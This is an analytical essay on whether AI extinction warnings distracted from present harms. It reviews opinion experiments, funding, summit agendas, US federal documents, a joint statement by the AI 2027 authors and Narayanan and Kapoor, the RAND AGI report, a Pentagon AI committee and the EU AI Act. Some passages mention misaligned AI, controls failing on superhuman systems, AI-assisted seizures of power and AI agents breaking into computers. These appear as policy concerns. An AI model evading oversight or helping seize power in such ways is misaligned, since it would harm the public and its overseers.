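The charge that the letter addressed "none" of the present harms was too strong, since its signatories had asked for liability and for ways to identify synthetic media. But they did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material out of training data or the artists whose work companies had used without permission. The dispute was mostly about emphasis, and about whether talk of powerful digital minds leads people to blame machines for what companies decide.

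In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The pause letter is a poor example of the effect on regulation, because its signatories wanted new regulators, audits and a six-month ban on the industry's main activity. The point about investment is harder to dismiss, because people who ran AI companies signed the May statement.

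"Distraction" can mean at least three things here. Warnings about extinction might make the public worry less about present harms, lead governments to work on the wrong problems, or divert money from people who deal with present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, claimed in October 2023 that the warnings were shifting both resources and legislators' attention. Each of these is a causal claim that could be true even if the others are false.

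### Price's argument for covering both kinds of risk

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials scoffed at the advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

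Price thinks the standard for AI should be much stricter because everyone's life is at stake. He offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. A modest case is therefore enough to justify investigating the risk, but setting it aside requires near certainty, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise for that.

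One objection is that anyone could block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem in general, but says it doesn't arise for AI because leading researchers give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. His reply depends on trusting those researchers, which the critics refuse to do.

The principle is also more useful for choosing which risks deserve attention than for deciding how much attention they deserve. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction comes to 800 expected deaths (leaving out future generations), and many ordinary hazards kill more people than that every year. At 1 in 100, the figure would be 80 million. The size of the budget therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which the principle can't provide.

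Price argues that regulators will have to deal with both present and future harms, that decisions made now may limit the choices available later, and that a single community working on both would waste less effort. He doesn't want attention to move from present harms to future ones. He thus answers the editorial's demand that people stop talking about extinction, but he doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the talk had done any damage.

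### What happens to public worry

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public opinion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people, surveying 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

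Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

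Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they judged AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

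The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
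| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

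The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate risks were positive, including the only clear one, whereas distraction should have lowered those ratings. Participants in every group of the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

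The only negative effect was a fall of 0.42 points on the ten-point scale for impact in May, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, but not with a fall as large as the one in May. The experiments differed somewhat, since the May one included Britons and asked each person about only one statement of each kind.

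Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi can't say whether the effects last or build up. People can also rate every risk highly, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for another. In ordinary life, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software. An experiment of this design can't detect that, because the researchers choose what participants read.

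In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question offered four messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

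The ranking is based on what people said would move them, not on actions such as signing petitions, and three messages per theme is a small sample. Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they take extinction seriously. If anything, that makes the result more credible, because it was unwelcome for their own cause. They now recommend campaigning on jobs and children in the hope that the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release, will also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could achieve age limits for chatbots and go no further.

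These studies refute the simple version of the claim about public worry, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. When people weigh the two, they are much more concerned about present harms. No study has tested whether extinction stories crowd other stories out of the news.

### Attention and money

Google searches and Twitter follower counts are rough measures of where attention went in 2023. Searches for AI ethics organisations and for prominent critics such as Gebru and Emily Bender mostly held steady or rose during and after the spring warnings. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

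In a simple statistical model of the search data that controls for general interest in AI, interest in existential risk mostly has no clear effect on interest in other AI topics. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk is associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. But these estimates are reliable only if nothing else drove both kinds of search at once, which is hard to believe in a year when a new AI product or lawsuit made the news almost every week. Follower counts have a different weakness, because critics may have gained followers by attacking the warnings, and people who followed them for the dispute were not necessarily interested in the harms.

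Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023 and remained very low afterwards. The Bletchley summit that November barely affected them. News of people who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots drew far more searches. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of one such death.

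The funding figures are fewer but more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after both warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but set no timetable.

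These grants rule out a sudden collapse in support for the best-known critics. They are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they cover a few recipients and two foundations, Ford and MacArthur, that were already committed to the subject. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may have been decided before the warnings. Nobody knows what the same groups would have received without the warnings, and the figures leave out government research budgets and the ethics teams inside companies, where a shift could be much larger. The available evidence leans against the claim about money but doesn't settle it, since it comes from the first few months and from the donors least likely to change their minds.

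### What governments worked on

The claim about government agendas has better support, at least for Britain in 2023. That November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle.

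This argument has some merit, because no country can protect itself alone from a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. But misinformation also crosses borders, and a summit attended by heads of government confers more prestige than a standards committee. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, while accepting that nobody could rule catastrophe out.

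Bletchley's most durable result was the AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched at the summit. It grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the government had set up earlier in the year. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to develop weapons. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

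Fear of far more capable AI clearly helped to create the institute, and without that fear the government would probably have acted later or on a smaller scale. The institute's work is still justified if AGI never arrives, because a government has good reason to find out whether a model on sale today can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The decision to leave out bias is the best evidence for the critics' complaint, but ministers justified it on grounds of national security and crime, not extinction.

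Later summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda. The themes of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, included public-interest AI, the future of work, and innovation and culture, and AI's environmental impact also received considerable attention. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India named its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress, with safety as one of seven working themes. If extinction warnings dominated the international agenda at Bletchley in 2023, they no longer did by the Paris summit 15 months later. This was at most a partial victory for critics of the warnings, since much of what replaced them was the promotion of investment and growth.

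In Washington, the warnings didn't push present harms aside even in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But bills are easy to introduce, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar argument later arose over which risks the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models should list.

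### Whether policy favours security over fairness and labour

In 2026 the trade publication TechTarget made a newer version of the complaint that leaves out extinction. It argued that governments respond quickly to AI risks that resemble familiar security threats, and with far less urgency to problems of fairness, transparency, labour and concentrated power. It based this partly on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of experts. The survey measures what experts fear, so it can test only half of the argument. Testing the claim about governments would require a count of what they have written.

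The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 categories of risk, experts who knew the subject spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

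The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and the concentration of power at 18 per cent. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, five categories were still above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No category fell below 5 per cent.

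These figures include catastrophes that wouldn't threaten anyone's existence. A bad enough run of AI-assisted fraud could count if it caused a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. Forecasting tournaments with a far higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. The survey's estimates also can't be added together to give the probability of at least one catastrophe.

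The ranking is more useful than the percentages. Inequality and the concentration of power, which the critics in 2023 wanted governments to tackle, appear in it beside the weapons and dangerous capabilities that worried the signatories. Experts who think about severe harm evidently don't separate present risks from future ones the way the two sides did in 2023.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other half of the argument. It analysed 684 American federal documents on AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, recorded which of the same 24 risks each document covered, and whether it set out specific measures or only mentioned the risk briefly.

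| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |

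TechTarget's claim is well supported for labour and the concentration of power, which federal documents hardly discuss. It is weaker for fairness. Almost four times as many documents mention security flaws as mention discrimination, but only twice as many set out detailed measures against security flaws as against discrimination, because documents that mention discrimination are more likely to go into detail. Transparency, which TechTarget also considered neglected, appears in 163 documents, more than cyberattacks and weapons do.

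The counts leave out general laws that cover these subjects, because Hung and colleagues included only documents that deal specifically with AI. A worker rejected by a biased hiring program can already sue under general discrimination law, and employment law applies whether or not a machine made the decision. Hung and colleagues warn that thin coverage in their sample doesn't prove that regulation is weak. The counts also give a bill that never passed the same weight as a binding law.

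Even so, the table fits poorly with the claim that talk of extinction caused the neglect of workers. The risk closest to the 2023 warnings, AI that pursues its own goals, appears in 38 documents, while inequality and worse jobs appear in 36. Both appear far less often than ordinary computer security, which governments had laws and agencies for long before the warnings. The imbalance more likely arises because officials act soonest on problems that an existing department knows how to handle.

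The evidence therefore refutes the claim that the warnings drove present harms off government agendas, though the warnings did shape one summit and one British institute. It does not settle whether they shifted policy somewhat away from present harms. Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents, so their totals can't show a change after the spring of 2023, but anyone with the same collection could sort it by date to check for one.

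## Policies meant to be right whether or not general AI comes soon

People who disagree about AGI can still support the same law. A trade unionist who objects to automated surveillance at work and a researcher who fears an AI takeover might both want companies to publish what they know about their systems' faults. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) advised people who work on AI policy to look for such overlaps instead of waiting for one side to win the argument about "near-term" and "long-term" risks. They called such a deal an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law, because the parties agree on what to do without resolving their different reasons for doing it.

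### Agreement without a shared theory

Stix and Maas credit agreements of this kind with landmark achievements such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend one only when the parties share an urgent practical problem and their disagreement looks intractable for now, either because nobody knows how to get the information that would resolve it or because the parties have no time to argue it out. The dispute over AGI's arrival is hard to resolve, since nobody can check a forecast of a one-off event before it happens. Whether the problem is urgent is more debatable, and Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes it is.

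Stix and Maas give the example of action against AI-generated disinformation. Someone concerned with the present may want to protect the next election, while someone concerned with AGI wants the public to still be able to reason clearly when it has to decide what to do about far more powerful systems. Limits on surveillance and covert persuasion also appeal to both. They protect privacy now and make it harder for one generation to use future AI to impose its values on all later generations. Stix and Maas also include rules for military AI, on which people from both camps had already worked together, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

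They also argue from history that a field has more influence on governments when it is united. Biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. An alliance of natural and social scientists campaigned against missile defences and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The missile-defence scientists are also a poor precedent for an alliance that agrees only on policies, because they shared a theory of nuclear deterrence too.

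Stix and Maas describe several ways such an agreement can fail. It may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when they will start to disagree. It is a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may end a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. A careless agreement may also cover only a principle, such as developing AI responsibly, without committing anyone to a specific measure like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

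### The joint statement of November 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, although it doesn't use their term. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any.

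Their agreement depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides broadly accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also accept that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. They think that building it would require a great deal of real-world feedback, which would limit the pace, and that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

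A footnote weakens this dividing line. In it, the *AI 2027* team says AI might stop being a normal technology "somewhat before the first strong AGI", particularly if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at many jobs to matching them at nearly all. If AI reached the first stage in 2032 and the second in 2037, it could be transforming the economy for five years without meeting the definition of strong AGI. A government that kept its ordinary rules until strong AGI arrived would then be late, even if it recognised the arrival at once.

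Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend. They would therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and refuse to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. No current system should control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on its own. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate systems both during and at the end of training, and whistleblowers should have better protection. Governments should build up technical expertise and watch for companies making rapid AI progress in secret. Both sides also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it.

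*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor call for the same disclosures for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas would expect. *AI 2027* argues that secrecy is worrying because AI research done by AI could lead to extremely rapid growth in AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent that growth, but they object to secrecy because it obstructs oversight in any case.

The two groups also stated where they would disagree, which makes their agreement less fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help contain AI even if alignment stays imperfect. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The team also thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe.

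Vagueness is a bigger problem. The demand for audits during training is specific, but a call for more expertise in government could be met by an office of five people or an agency of five thousand. In any case, the American government has preferred to persuade companies rather than compel them. When the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

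### How the statement's predictions have fared

The authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Progress has been at least that fast. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by 20 February 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. By September, GPT-6 Astra had come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, though only in the more favourable of the two set-ups.

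Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, as did *AI 2027*, that AI would saturate benchmarks rapidly and still fail at ordinary work, so rapid saturation doesn't show which view is right. Astra's much lower scores on office tasks and multi-step workflows fit the second part of that prediction so far. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between benchmark scores and real work, but a smaller one, and it treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

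The statement's prediction that AI before strong AGI will mostly be a tool that can't work alone for long periods looks less secure. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still judged that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability much higher, and AI agents also broke into outside organisations' computers that year. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on how long a "long period" is, which the statement doesn't specify. The footnote allows for such events, since AI can stop being a mere tool in one field while remaining unreliable in most others.

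The forecasts for 2029 are more specific but can't be checked yet. All the authors expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things. None would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

### A worked example

Someone who is unsure whether AGI will come soon can still compare policies by asking how each would turn out if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is considering an emergency plan for runaway AI research. The plan would cost 2 units in either case and yield 40 units only if AGI comes soon. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected gain is 40*p* − 2, which is positive whenever *p* is above 5 per cent.

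A second measure, hiring staff to test AI models, also costs 2 units and yields 40 if AGI comes soon. If AGI does not come soon, it yields 3 units, because the staff find faults in ordinary products. A third measure, a ban on training large models, has the same cost and the same benefit if AGI comes soon, but otherwise does 6 units of harm by delaying useful products.

| Measure | Net result if AGI comes soon | Net result if it does not | Worth doing if *p* is above |
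|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | +38 | −2 | 5% |
| Testing staff | +38 | +1 | 0% (always) |
| Training ban | +38 | −8 | about 17% |

A person who puts *p* at 2 per cent would accept only the testing staff. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent would also accept the emergency plan, and someone at 30 per cent would accept the ban as well. All three can therefore agree to hire the staff without discussing AGI.

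The result depends on the payoffs, which people dispute as much as the probability. If the emergency plan would yield 400 units instead of 40, it would be worth adopting at a probability of half of one per cent. Sarma and colleagues warn that reasoning of this kind, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The example also leaves out the option of waiting. A government that could impose the ban within a week of a clear warning would have little reason to impose it early, but it would have more reason to start training expert testers early because that takes longer than a week.

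### Matching a response to its evidence

The main practical question in the RAND report, published in April 2026, is how long a government can safely wait. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat AGI as military planners treat a war over Taiwan, preparing for it because it is plausible and serious, without first agreeing on its probability. There is good reason for this, since forecasts can shift by decades within a year. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier.

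One approach divides policies by what should prompt them. Security measures should respond to abilities that models have demonstrated, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Planners should base these measures on the shorter plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait for signs such as lost jobs or falling wages. But a legislature may need years to set up the systems that deliver it, so preparatory work has to start before the damage appears.

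Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks or do more than half of AI research. They want these signs to prompt a review rather than an automatic response, pointing out that AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. This is sensible, but if nobody is committed to acting on a review, planners can easily just schedule another one.

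They argue that support for domestic AI research should continue at a steady pace whatever people believe about timelines. This policy is less neutral than they suggest. If AGI is close and nobody knows how to control it, money that speeds up AI development could increase the danger, just as the training ban makes things worse if AGI is far off. Government testing of models is much easier to defend whether AGI is close or far off.

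GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. At least one inconsistency remained. One chapter gives the high scores on ARC-AGI-2, but a table in the next lists models as still well below expert level on it. The advice on timing doesn't depend on that point, but readers should check the report's account of current abilities against other sources.

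### Problems that later AI may come too late to solve

Some people who expect AGI soon think the only useful preparation is work on alignment. They reason that a misaligned superintelligent system will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people could. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against this view. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would force governments to make many decisions that are hard to reverse.

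*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some work can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand now helps only until that AI arrives. But other problems would arise before the AI that could solve them. A group of people could, for example, use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later and wiser system couldn't restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. The paper argues that this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, because helping willing people who already have some power is easier for AI than acting alone. AI may also become able to distort public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

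Some opportunities are also temporary. Rival countries or companies may agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the eventual winner will have little reason to agree afterwards. Institutions may also miss their chance to act, because AI can speed up research without speeding up parliaments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate this problem. If events had moved ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

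The argument about timing is persuasive even to someone who doubts that a century of progress will happen in a decade, because people could use quite limited AI to seize power. The proposals that follow from it depend on that forecast to different degrees. Better AI tools for forecasting and checking facts would be useful in any future, as would rules that prevent a few people from controlling the most capable AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also want early work on property claims in outer space and on the rights of digital beings. Most of that work's value depends on the forecast, so it resembles the emergency plan in the example more than the testing staff. It could still be worth doing at a modest cost, as long as nobody presents it as good policy in every future.

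### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In December 2025, the United States put some planning for AGI into law. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The department's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, whose members include the deputy heads of the armed services. It must meet at least quarterly. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, with a public version of everything unclassified, and the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

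The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. It must analyse which technologies could lead to such AI, and what American adversaries are doing with AI and might do with AGI. It also has to study how advanced AI would affect commanders, plan defences against hostile AI, and develop a strategy for keeping humans appropriately involved in decisions and able to override AI systems.

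The law doesn't define AGI, but this matters less because the mandate covers anything more advanced than existing AI and doesn't depend on anyone declaring that AGI has arrived. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress used very similar language, with the same deadline, to propose an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The broader wording that became law is better suited to a period when experts can't agree on whether a given model is AGI.

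Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of evidence proves little. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and depending on when it started, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle difficult disagreements.

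In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to examine China's security practices and what sabotage of advanced models might look like. Rivalry with China would justify much of this work even if nobody expected AGI.

The Pentagon's record with present AI is a reason for caution. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The same defence act also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, but the method isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems aren't due until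 January 2028. Congress will therefore receive advice about AGI before the department has to finish checking the AI it already has. The department may also consider speed more important. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Most of the committee's duties would make sense even if no one expected AGI. An army needs to know whether a commander can override an AI system, and what an enemy might do with one, however general the system is. The forecasts of routes to AGI are harder to justify without that expectation, though they take few resources. The committee mainly lacks people with the time to do the work.

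### What broad agreement can leave out

Looking only for policies that everyone accepts tends to rule out those that matter most to one side. Suppose the invented example included a fourth measure that costs 20 units and yields 200 if AGI comes soon and nothing otherwise. If the probability of AGI coming soon is 20 per cent, the measure has an expected net gain of 20 units, against 8.4 for the testing staff. If the probability is 5 per cent, it has an expected net loss of 10. Two people with these beliefs could agree on the testing staff but not on the fourth measure, even though one of them considers it more than twice as valuable.

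The joint statement has a gap of this sort. *AI 2027* treats it as more likely than not that AI will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, and expects most controls on AI to fail once it is superhuman. Yet the agreed list contains no limit on automating AI research. The list does include openness about this automation and having governments watch for it, but these may not help much if the process takes a few months.

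People who worry mainly about present harms have a similar complaint, because the list omits biased software, working conditions and compensation for artists. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of rapid change, but the critics who objected to the pause letter in 2023 did not take part, and an agreement that included them would probably be different.

Neither omission is a reason to reject the policies on the list. Each side can keep campaigning for more, and audits may produce evidence that raises the probability from 5 per cent to 20, or lowers it. Sarma and colleagues also recommend preparing contingency plans for AGI in the near term, which could reduce the conflict over expensive measures. A legislature might draft an emergency limit on AI research now, at little cost, and wait for stronger evidence before deciding whether to enact it. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations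 may not be ready in time if company leaders who expect AGI within a few years are right. Someone who believes those leaders has good reason to argue for the expensive measures now, but can't expect the sceptics to agree.

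## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Union legally requires several measures that the American government has mostly tried to persuade developers to adopt. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These rules, which were not in the first draft of the Act, can apply to models that are far from AGI.

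### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft combined prohibitions with an approval process adapted from product-safety law. A company's obligations depended on the purpose of its system. For example, software that screens job applicants could face strict rules, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Neither category suits a language model that can do both jobs and thousands of others.

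The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both had to approve the Act, and they filled this gap in stages.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | Suggests that it might need its own treatment |
| 2022 | French proposal in the Council | Treats it independently of other AI |
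| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Extends some duties for high-risk systems to it, but leaves the difficult details to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Creates separate, tiered duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk |

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which was among the first to point out the gap. In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT's release, it and other organisations told the Commission that the draft did not address models whose uses spanned several of its categories. The institute later published the 2023 pause letter, so it was probably motivated in part by concern about far more capable AI. But its argument would apply to any model with many uses. Uuk helped to shape the provisions and has an interest in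 presenting them as a success.

People who worried about AGI disagreed about how much the new category mattered to them. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Council's amendments, one contributor was excited that an important government was considering rules for general AI for the first time. Another thought that, given the definition of general purpose AI, the rules would be no more relevant to AGI alignment than the existing rules for "narrow" systems.

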